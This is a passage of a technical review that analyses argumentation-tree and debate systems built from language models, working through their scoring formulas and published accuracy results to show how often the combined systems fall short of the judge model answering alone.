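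With so few contests, a single different answer from the judge can reverse this. Suppose the refutation wins two contests and loses the third. The supporter that beat it is now unbeaten, so the Bradley–Terry model gives that supporter nearly all of the strength and the refutation almost none. The claim then passes with a strength above 0.7.

How much one contest matters also depends on whether ART scores the claim. Wadhwa and colleagues don't state this outright, but the evidence suggests that the claim has a fixed base score of 0.5. Their judge scores only the arguments attached to a parent, and the claim has no parent. In their example, a medical claim has two arguments with equal individual scores. Equal arguments leave a claim at its base score, and this one stands at 0.5 before the contest. After the contest, the arguments have scores of 0.7 and 0.4, and the paper puts the claim at 0.8,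 although its own formula gives 0.65. The accuracy results also suggest a fixed base score. With Llama 3.3 70B in both roles, the paper's ArgLLM baseline is much less accurate than direct questioning on StrategyClaim. This is usually true of the neutral version of ArgLLM, but usually not of the version that scores the claim.

ART's main results use a neutral claim with one argument on each side. In this setting, the single contest between the two arguments decides the verdict. The winner's Bradley–Terry strength is 1 and the loser's is 0, so the winner's blended score is at least 0.5 and the loser's is at most 0.5. Suppose the judge gives the supporter 0.3 and the attacker 0.9 individually, but prefers the supporter when it sees them together. The blended scores are then 0.65 and 0.45, and the claim passes with a score of 0.6. The individual scores, however far apart, affect the verdict only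 if the judge declares a tie or the generator has produced an argument for just one side.

Wadhwa and colleagues report that ART pushes claims' scores further from 0.5 than ArgLLM does, and they take this as a sign that the scores are more decisive and better calibrated. With one argument on each side, the arithmetic alone would produce that pattern. If the two arguments have equal individual scores, the contest moves the claim's score to 0.75 or 0.25 whether the judge thought the winner was far better or barely better, so a score of 0.75 doesn't show that the judge was confident.

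The order of the arguments may also bias the verdict. ART's comparison prompt always places the supporting argument before the attacking one, and the judge compares each pair only once. If Llama 3.3 70B favours the first argument here, as it did in the tests by Ocampo and colleagues, ART will accept too many claims. But ART's prompt labels each argument's side, and its material differs from that used in those tests, so the size of any such bias is unknown.

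### Saturation near 0 and 1

A judge that gives almost every argument a high score causes a different problem. Suppose there are three arguments on each side and the judge gives all of them at least 0.8. Each side's combined score is then between 0.992 and 1, so the two sides can differ by at most 0.008. From a neutral start, the claim's final score is between 0.496 and 0.504. The formula still produces a verdict, but an error in the third decimal place could change it.

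A score of exactly 1 is worse, because it makes its side's combined strength 1 whatever the other arguments' scores are. If each side has an argument with a score of 1, the two sides cancel out and the claim keeps its base score. A user can then correct any of the other scores without changing the verdict, which removes much of the benefit of being able to inspect the tree.

Jin and colleagues found that the models they used as judges often gave scores of 0 or 1 without good reason, and otherwise tended to score arguments between 0.8 and 1 regardless of quality. ARGORA therefore bars scores of exactly 0 and 1. It instructs the judge to treat 0.5 as the normal score for an adequate argument and to expect most scores to fall between 0.30 and 0.70. With scores in that range, three arguments on each side can leave a neutral claim anywhere from 0.34 to 0.66, so differences in argument quality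 can affect the result. ArgLLM's scoring prompt is less strict and encourages moderate scores when the judge is unsure.

Keeping scores in the middle stops weak arguments from saturating the formula, but it also makes it easier for them to outweigh a strong one. Under DF-QuAD, an attacker is certain to defeat a neutral claim, regardless of the number of supporters, only if its strength is 1. A judge that follows ARGORA's recommended range can give even a conclusive refutation at most 0.7, and two ordinary supporters at 0.5 combine to 0.75.

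Near-identical arguments can push the formula's strengths towards 0 or 1 even when their individual scores are moderate. This happened in early versions of ARGORA, where removing one such argument barely changed the result because the others duplicated it. ARGORA now converts each argument into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and drops arguments that are too similar to those already in the tree. MArgE can merge similar arguments in a similar way, but this lowered its accuracy slightly on average.

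These filters compare the meaning of the text, so they can miss arguments that differ in meaning but rest on the same evidence. Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, give an example from equipment maintenance. One argument is that a fault code indicates a bad temperature sensor, and another is that a technician replaced the sensor. Both come from the same service record, and the technician may have replaced the sensor because of the code. A formula that counts them separately overstates the strength of the evidence. To correct for this, the system would have to record where each argument's evidence came from.

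### Compression by a logistic rule

Akhtar and Freeman use a formula that loses information in another way. In their system, which helps companies label equipment data, agents argue over candidate labels. The formula takes each argument's base score, adds 0.3 times the strength of every supporter, and subtracts 0.3 times the strength of every attacker. It then puts the total, u, through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Because the arguments support and attack each other in both directions, the system repeats the calculation ten times, until the strengths settle.

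This rule changes an argument's base score even when no other argument is attached to it. A score of 0 becomes 0.50 and a score of 1 becomes 0.73, so the judge's full range of scores shrinks to less than a quarter of the scale. Isolated arguments stay in the same order, but the shift affects a candidate label's total, which is the sum of its supporters' strengths minus the sum of its challengers'. An isolated supporting argument that the judge scores 0 still adds 0.50 to that total, only 0.23 less than one scored 1.

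In their worked example, an air-conditioning unit has a fault, and the candidate causes are sensor drift and a damaged damper linkage. Sensor drift leads 0.907 to 0.839, partly because of an argument, scored at 0.80, that cites a service bulletin about drifting sensors. The bulletin doesn't cover this unit's serial number. If the judge lowered the argument's score to 0 for that reason, the total for sensor drift would fall only to about 0.65, whereas deleting the argument would lower it to about −0.04. The invalid argument therefore adds almost 0.7 to that total even with a score of zero.

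Akhtar and Freeman chose the base scores in this example by hand and did not test whether the rule gives accurate labels. They recognise that an argument's presence can matter more than a modest change in its score, and they want inapplicable sources removed before scoring. DF-QuAD avoids the problem because an argument with a strength of 0 multiplies the product by 1. A designer can check any other formula by adding an argument with a score of 0 and seeing whether the verdict changes.

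### What the scores leave out

Better formulas can reduce these losses, but they all compute the verdict from only the base scores and the links. Two claims whose trees have the same shape and the same scores therefore get the same verdict, even if the judge could correctly label one true and the other false.

The scores lose some of what the judge knows about how the arguments relate to each other. In the bat example, the judge may understand that the supporting arguments are all compatible with bats being able to see, so none of them answers the refutation, but separate scores for each argument can't record this. The judge could produce the right verdict by lowering the scores of the three supporting arguments, but then it would be choosing scores to fit a conclusion, and a reader would find harmless true statements marked as bad arguments.

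The scoring criteria can also exclude knowledge that the judge would otherwise use. ARGORA's base score is the average of three ratings: whether the argument addresses the task, whether it offers reasoning or evidence, and whether it is logically sound. None of these ratings covers whether the argument is true, so an invented fact with a coherent explanation could score well on all three even if the judge recognises that it is invented. ArgLLM's prompt, however, includes an instruction to consider whether an argument is correct and truthful.

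Scoring the claim is the simplest way to use more of the judge's knowledge, although it reduces that knowledge to a single number. ARGORA also uses a second method, in which the model that scored the arguments reads the competing answers and a condensed transcript, without the scores or the tree, and rates its confidence in each answer. If its top-rated answer differs from the formula's winner, the system looks for a single support or attack link whose removal would make the judge's answer win under the formula. It accepts the change only if the judge's confidence in its answer is at least as high as the formula's confidence in the original winner, and if the benefit outweighs a penalty for changing the tree.

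When no single deletion would change the winner, the formula's answer stands regardless of how sure the judge is. With GPT-4o mini in every role and DF-QuAD as the formula, this override changed accuracy by at most about half a point on each of seven test sets. The judge probably had little knowledge to add, since it was the same model that had proposed the answers. A better-informed judge would be a more demanding test of the override.

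## What a stronger judge adds in argument trees

The ART tests by Wadhwa and colleagues and the MArgE tests by Ng and colleagues measure what a stronger judge adds to an argument tree. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B in the ART tests and GPT-4o mini in the MArgE tests. In both experiments, when the judge scored only the arguments, the tree was still much less accurate than the judge itself.

### From self-judging to a 70B judge

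Wadhwa and colleagues tested four small generators on three sets of claims. They ran each generator's arguments through two kinds of tree, first with the generator as judge and then with Llama 3.3 70B as judge. The ArgLLM tree uses only the judge's scores, while ART also uses the judge's comparisons. Every tree had one supporting and one attacking argument.

Each arrow in the table points from accuracy with self-judging to accuracy with the 70B judge. All figures are percentages, and the gains and shortfalls come from subtracting the published accuracies.

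| Test set | Generator | Generator asked directly | ArgLLM tree | Gain | ART | Gain | ART's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedClaim | Llama 3B | 51.4 | 52.2 → 58.7 | 6.5 | 53.7 → 65.0 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| MedClaim | Llama 8B | 54.5 | 54.9 → 62.9 | 8.0 | 56.0 → 63.6 | 7.6 | 12.4 |
| MedClaim | Mistral-7B | 51.4 | 47.1 → 54.3 | 7.2 | 52.8 → 57.7 | 4.9 | 18.3 |
| MedClaim | Mixtral | 58.7 | 61.5 → 62.3 | 0.8 | 57.7 → 61.7 | 4.0 | 14.3 |
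| MedClaim | Llama 70B | 76.0 | 67.7 | – | 69.0 | – | 7.0 |
| StrategyClaim | Llama 3B | 58.6 | 55.6 → 61.4 | 5.8 | 57.6 → 62.6 | 5.0 | 18.4 |
| StrategyClaim | Llama 8B | 58.2 | 58.8 → 64.4 | 5.6 | 59.2 → 71.4 | 12.2 | 9.6 |
| StrategyClaim | Mistral-7B | 59.4 | 55.2 → 65.6 | 10.4 | 58.4 → 70.0 | 11.6 | 11.0 |
| StrategyClaim | Mixtral | 55.6 | 62.0 → 64.4 | 2.4 | 63.6 → 68.8 | 5.2 | 12.2 |
| StrategyClaim | Llama 70B | 81.0 | 68.4 | – | 75.8 | – | 5.2 |
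| TruthfulClaim | Llama 3B | 62.2 | 60.6 → 65.2 | 4.6 | 63.8 → 67.0 | 3.2 | 14.6 |
| TruthfulClaim | Llama 8B | 63.0 | 59.8 → 67.8 | 8.0 | 68.2 → 75.6 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| TruthfulClaim | Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 57.2 → 68.2 | 11.0 | 59.8 → 69.2 | 9.4 | 12.4 |
| TruthfulClaim | Mixtral | 66.6 | 62.8 → 71.4 | 8.6 | 61.6 → 78.0 | 16.4 | 3.6 |
| TruthfulClaim | Llama 70B | 81.6 | 68.4 | – | 79.4 | – | 2.2 |

The 70B judge improved accuracy in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 6.6 points in the ArgLLM tree and 8.2 points in ART. A single gain can be off by a few points, so the 0.8-point gain for Mixtral on MedClaim is weak evidence on its own. But 24 gains with no losses are unlikely to be due to chance.

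The row for Mixtral on MedClaim may contain a mistake. In the main results, ART scores 57.7% with self-judging and 61.7% with the 70B judge, but an appendix lists 56.2% and 65.3% for what should be the same set-up. The appendix figures match the main results for a version of ART that uses only the contests, so one of the tables may have the two versions' figures swapped. With the appendix figures, ART's average gain would be 8.6 points.

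Wadhwa and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to removing self-affirmation bias. Their experiment can't show this, because the new judge was both a different model and a much more capable one. To isolate the bias, they would have needed a separate judge about as capable as the generator. The three rows of the table in which Llama 70B judged its own arguments have the highest ART accuracy on each test set.

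### The same judge without the arguments

When asked directly, Llama 3.3 70B was right on 76.0% of MedClaim, 81.0% of StrategyClaim and 81.6% of TruthfulClaim. None of the argument trees it judged matched that accuracy. With the four small generators and the 70B model as judge, ART averaged 12.0 points below the 70B model's direct answers. Switching to the 70B judge closed about 40% of the gap between self-judging and those direct answers.

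When Llama 70B also wrote the arguments, ART's shortfall averaged 4.8 points. Better arguments therefore recovered about seven of the 12 points lost. The other five were lost even though no weaker model took part, so they must come from the tree itself, which required the model to express what it knew as one argument for each side and then judge them. Better arguments helped less in the ArgLLM tree, where the shortfall fell only from 15.7 to 11.4 points.

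Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that ART consistently outperforms direct and chain-of-thought prompting. With the 70B judge, ART beat the small generators' direct answers in 11 of 12 cases, but this compares a system that includes a 70B model with one that doesn't. Even with that judge, ART did worse in five of the 12 cases than the small generator alone using the better of its two prompting methods. Llama 8B, for example, reached 73.6% on StrategyClaim with chain-of-thought prompting, compared with 71.4% when it wrote arguments for the 70B judge. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that chain-of-thought prompting often does better with larger models, and suggest that the arguments can add noise.

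Without the stronger judge, the argument tree barely improved accuracy. When the four small models judged their own arguments, ART averaged 59.4%, compared with 59.2% for their direct answers and 62.4% with chain-of-thought prompting.

### Three small generators and GPT-4o mini

The three generators in MArgE were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini. GPT-4o mini gave each of their arguments one of seven labels, from "certain" to "uncertain", which the system converted to base scores between 0.95 and 0.05.

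Ng and colleagues tried a neutral claim and one that GPT-4o mini rated on a five-step scale from "true" to "false". The tree results below are averages over three runs. The single-model and vote figures use the better of direct and chain-of-thought prompting.

| System | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single generator | 71.0 | 65.2 | 60.2 |
| Majority vote of the three generators | 72.4 | 64.2 | 57.0 |
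| Tree, only the arguments scored, depth 1 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| Tree, only the arguments scored, depth 2 | 68.9 | 68.5 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| Tree, claim also scored, depth 1 | 83.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Tree, claim also scored, depth 2 | 83.7 | 80.4 | 73.3 |

When GPT-4o mini scored only the arguments, the depth-1 tree was 8.7, 9.9 and 18.0 points less accurate than GPT-4o mini itself. The average gap of 12.2 points is almost the same as ART's, although the two systems use different judges and trees. With these scores, the depth-1 tree was on average only 1.8 points more accurate than a plain vote among the small models.

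MedClaim had the largest shortfall. Ng and colleagues suggest that much of the medical knowledge in the tree comes from the small models, which have less of it.

Scoring the claim raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 points across all tested versions. The tree then overtook GPT-4o mini on TruthfulClaim and StrategyClaim but stayed behind on MedClaim.

### The judge's own answer in the claim's score

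The original ArgLLM experiments suggest how much of this improvement comes from the arguments and how much from the judge's own opinion of the claim. Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on all three sets and an eighth, GPT-4o, on MedClaim. They also asked each model how confident it was in the claim without showing it any arguments, and counted any answer above 50% as True.

The first column of results averages all 22 combinations of model and test set.

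| Method | Average accuracy | GPT-4o mini on StrategyClaim | GPT-4o on MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 67.3 | 77 | 85 |
| Chain-of-thought | 68.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Confidence in the claim, no arguments | 66.4 | 74 | 82 |
| Tree, neutral claim, depth 1 | 61.0 | 66 | 74 |
| Tree, neutral claim, depth 2 | 62.2 | 67 | 76 |
| Tree, claim scored, depth 1 | 66.7 | 74 | 83 |
| Tree, claim scored, depth 2 | 66.0 | 75 | 80 |

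Scoring the claim improved the depth-1 tree by 5.7 points, to 66.7%. But the models' confidence in the claim was 66.4% accurate without any arguments, so the arguments added only 0.3 points. In 18 of the 22 combinations, accuracy with and without arguments differed by less than two points. Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLM performs about as well as chain-of-thought prompting. This is roughly true of the version that scores the claim, but the neutral version was about eight points worse than chain-of-thought.

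A more capable model barely narrowed the gap between the neutral tree and direct answering. On MedClaim, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o in both roles raised the tree's accuracy from 62% to 74% and the accuracy of direct answering from 74% to 85%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 11.

The arguments may matter more in MArgE, because they come from other models and can contain facts that GPT-4o mini did not generate. They can also outweigh GPT-4o mini's own rating of a claim, especially when that rating is uncertain. A claim rated "probably false" is accepted if support exceeds attack by more than about 0.33, while one rated "false" needs a margin of about 0.47.

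The small models also contribute their own verdicts. Llama and Phi are prompted to decide whether the claim is likely to be true and to write mostly arguments for that side, so the number of arguments on each side partly reflects their own judgments. The whole system therefore works somewhat like a vote among four models in which GPT-4o mini has the most weight. Ng and colleagues don't report how accurate such a vote would be, or how accurate GPT-4o mini's five-step rating is by itself, so we can't tell exactly how much the arguments add. The complete system scored between 4.5 points below and 3.5 points above GPT-4o mini's best direct result.

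### Whether the wins over the judge are real

Some of these differences are small enough to be luck. The margin of error of about 3.5 points on 500 claims is roughly two standard errors. At 80% accuracy, one standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. MArgE's best lead on StrategyClaim is 1.0 point, which is five claims out of 500. That is no evidence that it beats GPT-4o mini.

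The lead of 3.5 points on TruthfulClaim is harder to dismiss. Both systems answered the same 500 claims, so the uncertainty depends on how many claims only one of them got right. Ng and colleagues don't give this number. If it was 75, the lead would be about two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and if it was 100, the lead would fall below that threshold. They report that accuracy varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 1.9 points. But that measures the randomness in the models' output, and a different set of 500 claims could still have given a different result.

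The main results also report the better of two merging methods, a practice that can make noise look like an improvement. Deciding in advance to keep all the arguments would have given the same figures here, because that method was at least as accurate as merging similar arguments in every configuration. GPT-4o mini had a similar advantage, since its score is the better of two prompting methods.

The improvement on TruthfulClaim is probably real but small. All four versions of MArgE that scored the claim beat GPT-4o mini there, with accuracies from 82.6% to 83.7%, but all four did worse than GPT-4o mini on MedClaim.

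### Results with newer models

Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini are two years old, and newer models might write or score arguments better. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) ran ArgLLM with DeepSeek-V4-Flash both generating and judging the arguments. They tested it on 2,186 claims about the outcomes of debates and discussions, such as whether a reply changed a forum user's mind or whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case. The model could read the discussion but not its result.

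With a neutral claim and one argument on each side, ArgLLM was right 65.7% of the time, 8.7 points below the 74.4% that DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached when asked directly. The newer model did not remove this shortfall, although the test doesn't repeat the earlier ones, since predicting who won a debate differs from checking a fact.

Han and colleagues also built their own tree, Qnt-Arg, which did better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes arguments from the point of view of each speaker in the discussion, then rates each argument and its link to the claim separately. The claim's base score comes from Perplexity Decider, a model that returns probabilities for a given set of answers. At depth 2, Qnt-Arg was 78.4% accurate, compared with 77.0% for Perplexity Decider alone. Replacing the claim's base score with a neutral 0.5 lowered the tree's accuracy by 3.7 points, to below that of Perplexity Decider alone.

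The arguments helped only when Perplexity Decider's confidence was low. On claims where it gave its answer a probability of at least 0.8 (about 1,270 claims, judging from the reported percentages), the tree corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 33. On the remaining 900 or so, the tree raised accuracy by about four points.

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, tried training the judge. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 750 claims that could be true, false or uncertain. Every claim started with a score of 0.5. Without training, the tree was right on 58.5% of the claims, while the same model asked directly was right on 63.5%. Giving every argument a score of 0.5 produced 55.5%, so Qwen's judgments of the arguments added only three percentage points.

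The researchers then trained a version of Qwen to score arguments so that the formula's verdict would match the correct label. On the same arguments as before, this judge raised accuracy to 67.7%, which is 4.2 points above the untrained model's direct answers and 1.8 points above Qwen trained to give the label directly, although the 1.8-point lead is about one standard error. On a second set, of real-world claims, the tree with the trained judge matched the untrained model's direct answers but not the best direct system. Training the generator instead of the judge raised the tree's accuracy on the 750 claims by only 0.6 points.

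A better judge can therefore make up a neutral tree's shortfall, but perhaps not by judging arguments better. Freedman and colleagues tested whether their scorers could rank arguments of decreasing quality. The untrained model's ranking correlated at 0.88 with the intended order, while the judge that gave the best verdicts reached only 0.71. When they added a training objective that rewarded correct rankings, the correlation rose to 0.92 but accuracy fell back to 58.4%. The most accurate judge may have learned to give high scores to arguments whose conclusions it already predicted to be true. If so, that prediction was affecting the verdict through the arguments' scores, even though the claim itself started at 0.5.

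### Deeper and wider trees

A second layer of arguments can counter a misleading argument before it affects the claim, but it has made little difference in most systems. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding that layer.

| Pipeline | Claim's base score | Change from depth 1 to depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ArgLLM, original tests | Neutral | +1.2 |
| ArgLLM, original tests | Model's own score | −0.7 |
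| MArgE | Neutral | −1.2 |
| MArgE | GPT-4o mini's score | +0.9 |
| ArgLLM tree with Llama 70B as judge | Neutral | +0.9 |
| ArgLLM with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Neutral | −1.1 |
| Qnt-Arg | Perplexity Decider's score | +0.1 |
| ART with Llama 70B as judge | Neutral | −12.7 |

Ng and colleagues suggest that deeper trees help when the judge scores the claim and add instability when it doesn't. The original ArgLLM tests show the opposite pattern, so the small changes from deeper trees are probably mostly noise. In MArgE with two generators, the second layer also roughly tripled the text that GPT-4o mini had to process, from about 4,000 tokens per claim to about 13,000.

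ART's result is much worse than the others. At depth 2 it was less accurate than the ArgLLM tree in all 15 combinations of generator and test set, by 9.4 points on average. For example, with Llama 70B in both roles on StrategyClaim, accuracy was 75.8% with ArgLLM and 58.2% with ART. Wadhwa and colleagues nevertheless write that ART outperforms ArgLLM in these larger trees. Both the figures and the claim also appear in the version published at EACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, so the figures aren't a slip in the preprint.

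ART's contests could cause part of this drop. At depth 2, each of the claim's two arguments has its own supporter and attacker. If these two have equal individual scores, the contest between them gives the winner a lead of 0.5, which moves the argument above them halfway to 1 or halfway to 0. When the stronger of the claim's arguments moves down and the weaker one moves up, the weaker one always ends up ahead and the verdict flips. If the judge decided these contests at random, this would happen for a quarter of all claims, and ART's average accuracy would fall from 69.0% to about 59.5%. The reported average is 56.3%, which is worse than random decisions would produce. This suggests a fault in the program or in the reported numbers, so the result is weak evidence about depth in general.

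Wadhwa and colleagues also report that wider trees improve performance, but their figures support this only weakly. Using two arguments on each side instead of one raised the ArgLLM tree's accuracy by 1.0 point on average. For ART, the average change was 0.1 points, with nine gains and six losses. Averaging the scores of two separate small trees was slightly worse than using one and took twice the computation.

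### Why not just ask the judge?

If the judge is more accurate alone, a designer who wants correct answers has little reason to build a tree. Both groups say accuracy isn't the only aim. Wadhwa and colleagues, most of whom work at the bank Capital One, cite decisions that people must be able to audit and dispute. A fixed calculation produces the verdict from the arguments and scores, so the tree, unlike a model's written reasoning, is by definition a faithful account of how the system reached its verdict.

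Users can also challenge a verdict by adding arguments. Freedman and colleagues prove that the effect is as predictable as that of changing a score. A new argument for the claim never lowers the claim's strength, and one against the claim never raises it.

This kind of faithfulness covers only the step from scores to verdict. The reader can see that the judge gave an argument 0.9, but not why, and the score comes from the same kind of opaque model that the tree was meant to make accountable. The problem is greater when the judge also scores the claim. That version recovers most of the lost accuracy, but largely by using the judge's unexplained opinion of the claim. A user who asks why a claim failed may learn only that the judge rated it 0.05 before considering any arguments. The neutral version therefore explains the most, but it loses about 12 points of accuracy, based on the figures for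 ART and MArgE.

Human corrections could make up for that loss of accuracy. On 500 claims, ART with small generators would give about 162 wrong verdicts on average, compared with about 102 for Llama 70B alone. To match Llama 70B, reviewers would have to correct about 60 of the 162, plus one more for each correct verdict they changed to a wrong one. That may be realistic for an expert with time to study a few important cases, but not for someone checking thousands of claims.

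*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) builds argument trees from policy documents, with a decision option at the root instead of a factual claim. The trees are reused across cases, so reviewers could save effort by fixing a bad argument once, which could improve every later decision that depends on it. Correcting a model's direct answer doesn't carry over to later decisions. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) offers argument trees as an interactive system, which should make it easier to test how people use them.

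A designer could also show users the tree next to the judge's direct answer. This would keep the judge's accuracy, but the tree would no longer determine the verdict and could even support the opposite conclusion. The tree would be no more faithful than any other explanation written alongside an answer.

The case for argument trees thus depends on whether people can find and fix mistakes in the trees. The accuracy tests don't measure this, since they use the trees as the models produced them. In their 2026 paper, Freedman and colleagues still list as future work a study of whether the explanations help people make decisions.

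## A strong judge reading a debate between weaker models

Unlike the judge in an argument tree, a judge that reads a debate gives the verdict itself, so it could ignore the debaters and answer as it would alone. Ng and colleagues ran debates with GPT-4o mini as the judge, using the same three sets of claims as for their trees. In 30 of 36 results, the judge was less accurate than when they asked it about the claims without a debate.

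The debaters were pairs of the small models from the tree experiments: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini. In each debate, one model had to argue for the correct verdict on the claim and the other for the wrong one, regardless of what each would have answered on its own. After three rounds, GPT-4o mini read the transcript and decided.

Ng and colleagues print the prompts for their trees and direct questions but not for the debate judge, so it is unclear whether they told GPT-4o mini to use its own knowledge or go by the transcript. A judge that goes only by the transcript should side with whoever argued better, even when that side's answer contradicts the judge's own knowledge.

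### From 59.4% to 84.2% with the same judge

The table gives GPT-4o mini's accuracy, in percent, for every assignment of roles. The row of averages is calculated from the other figures.

| Argues for the right verdict | Argues for the wrong verdict | Speaks first | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Phi | Phi | 84.2 | 79.6 | 63.0 |
| Llama | Phi | Llama | 82.2 | 76.2 | 66.4 |
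| Phi | Llama | Llama | 68.4 | 64.0 | 49.4 |
| Phi | Llama | Phi | 59.4 | 56.8 | 55.2 |
| Mistral | Phi | Phi | 83.8 | 77.2 | 58.2 |
| Mistral | Phi | Mistral | 81.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |
| Phi | Mistral | Mistral | 67.2 | 63.4 | 61.2 |
| Phi | Mistral | Phi | 60.6 | 57.4 | 63.8 |
| Llama | Mistral | Mistral | 80.8 | 73.8 | 63.8 |
| Llama | Mistral | Llama | 76.0 | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | Llama | Llama | 76.8 | 71.6 | 56.4 |
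| Mistral | Llama | Mistral | 67.6 | 66.8 | 63.0 |
| Average of the twelve | | | 74.0 | 68.9 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | | | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |

On TruthfulClaim, the judge was right about 83% of the time when Llama argued for the right verdict against Phi, and about 64% of the time when they swapped sides. In the worst case, its accuracy was 59.4%, so it must have misjudged at least 104 of the 500 claims after reading the debate, despite judging them correctly alone.

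The best result, 84.2%, is four points above GPT-4o mini alone, but nobody could obtain it in practice, because the designer would have to know which side of every debate is right in order to assign it to Llama. A useless judge that always agreed with Llama would score 100% under that assignment and 0% under the reverse, so the average over both is a fairer estimate. For the four Llama and Phi assignments on TruthfulClaim, that average is 73.6%, which is 6.6 points below GPT-4o mini alone. Over all twelve assignments, the shortfall is about 6 points on TruthfulClaim, 11 on StrategyClaim and 15 on MedClaim.

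Six of the 36 results beat GPT-4o mini alone, and in five of them Phi, the smallest model, argued for the wrong verdict. Phi's weakness seems to be in debating rather than in knowledge. On MedClaim, Phi was the most accurate of the three small models when asked directly, yet the judge did worse when Phi argued for the right verdict (57.4% on average) than when it argued for the wrong one (62.7%).

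The speaking order also affected the judge's accuracy. On TruthfulClaim and StrategyClaim, the judge was more accurate in all twelve comparisons when the debater with the wrong verdict spoke first, by five to six points on average. On MedClaim, the judge was less accurate in all six comparisons when that debater spoke first, by about four points. The judge apparently favoured the second speaker on the first two sets and the first speaker on MedClaim, and Ng and colleagues don't explain why. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by having both debaters write at the same time and showing the arguments in both orders.

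Ng and colleagues also report how many tokens (word fragments) each system used per claim, averaged over the three pairs of small models.

| | GPT-4o mini, input | GPT-4o mini, output | Small models, input | Small models, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 490 | 237 | 1,749 | 285 |
| Tree, depth 1 | 3,830 | 100 | 589 | 182 |
| Tree, depth 2 | 12,449 | 325 | 2,019 | 708 |

The judge has less to process in a debate because it reads one transcript, whereas the tree sends it a separate prompt for every argument. Ng and colleagues estimate that scoring several arguments in one prompt would cut the tree's GPT-4o mini input by about 70%, perhaps with a small loss of accuracy. In this comparison, GPT-4o mini scored the claim as well as the arguments in each tree, and the trees were more accurate than the average debate on all three sets.

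If each debater spoke once per round, 285 tokens of output comes to fewer than 50 per speech, or one or two sentences. That leaves little room to present evidence or answer an objection. Asking GPT-4o mini directly, without debaters, was more accurate than the average debate on every set.

### A newer judge with weak debaters

*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) used GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, to judge debates between small models. The shortfall was even larger.

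Their debaters choose their own answers and argue for them in turn, in at most five sentences each. If all agree after the first round, that answer is final without the judge. Otherwise, GPT-5-mini scores each debater's argument from 0 to 5 on eight qualities, including factual grounding and logical structure, and the answer with the highest average score leads. The debaters then revise their arguments and the judge scores them again. If the same answer leads twice, it wins. If not, the system uses a majority vote.

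The table shows accuracy with five debaters drawn from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini. Each set has 100 questions, and the figures are averages over five runs. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests with four and ten options, and CUAD asks yes-or-no questions about contracts.

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | CUAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate decided by majority | 76.0 | 53.8 | 68.2 | 68.6 |
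| Debate judged by GPT-5-mini | 77.0 | 54.0 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 90.8 | 82.8 | 77.0 | 83.4 |

Adding GPT-5-mini as a judge improved on the vote by at most 1.2 points, while the shortfall from the judge's own score ranged from 8.2 to 28.8 points. Much of this follows from the rules. The judge can only choose among answers that a debater has proposed, which matters most when there are ten options, and it cannot overrule a wrong answer that the debaters agree on at the start. It helped more when all five debaters were copies of Phi-4-mini, the weakest model, raising accuracy on MMLU from 60.0% to 68.4%, still 22 points below GPT-5-mini's own score.

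Comparing the results only with the debaters' own accuracy can hide such a shortfall. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), the larger model Gemma-2-27B settled debates between smaller models, and the final answers were more accurate than the smaller models' own in 20 of 21 settings. But the relevant baseline is the 79.2% that Gemma-2-27B scored by itself.

### Five copies of GPT-5.2 checking answers

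Debate clearly helped in a side study in *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper develops a method for generating new mathematics problems, which requires a reliable way to check answers. In the side study, they gave GPT-5.2 a total of 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition problems. Each problem had one correct answer and two or three wrong ones (137 wrong answers in all).

The baseline was a single GPT-5.2 judge at low reasoning effort. The debate used five copies of the same model at the same setting, each with its own job:

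- checking the algebra and formal consistency
- checking whether the theorems apply
- solving the problem independently
- testing boundary cases and optimality
- cross-checking with numerical or symbolic calculations

Each copy makes its own check, considers the best argument against its view, and reports whether the evidence supports the answer, refutes it, or is insufficient. In later rounds, each copy sees the vote tally and the open disagreements, and must answer an opposing claim and make a new check. The debate ends when all five copies agree after at least two rounds, or after five rounds if they don't. The system accepts an answer only if at least three copies find that the evidence supports it.

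In this set-up, the same model fills every role and a counting rule determines the verdict, so no strong judge evaluates a debate between weaker models. The results below are averages over three runs. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the system accepts.

| | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.1% | 87.7% |
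| Precision | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Recall | 52.3% | 63.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 137 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Correct answers rejected, of 58 | 27.7 | 21.0 |
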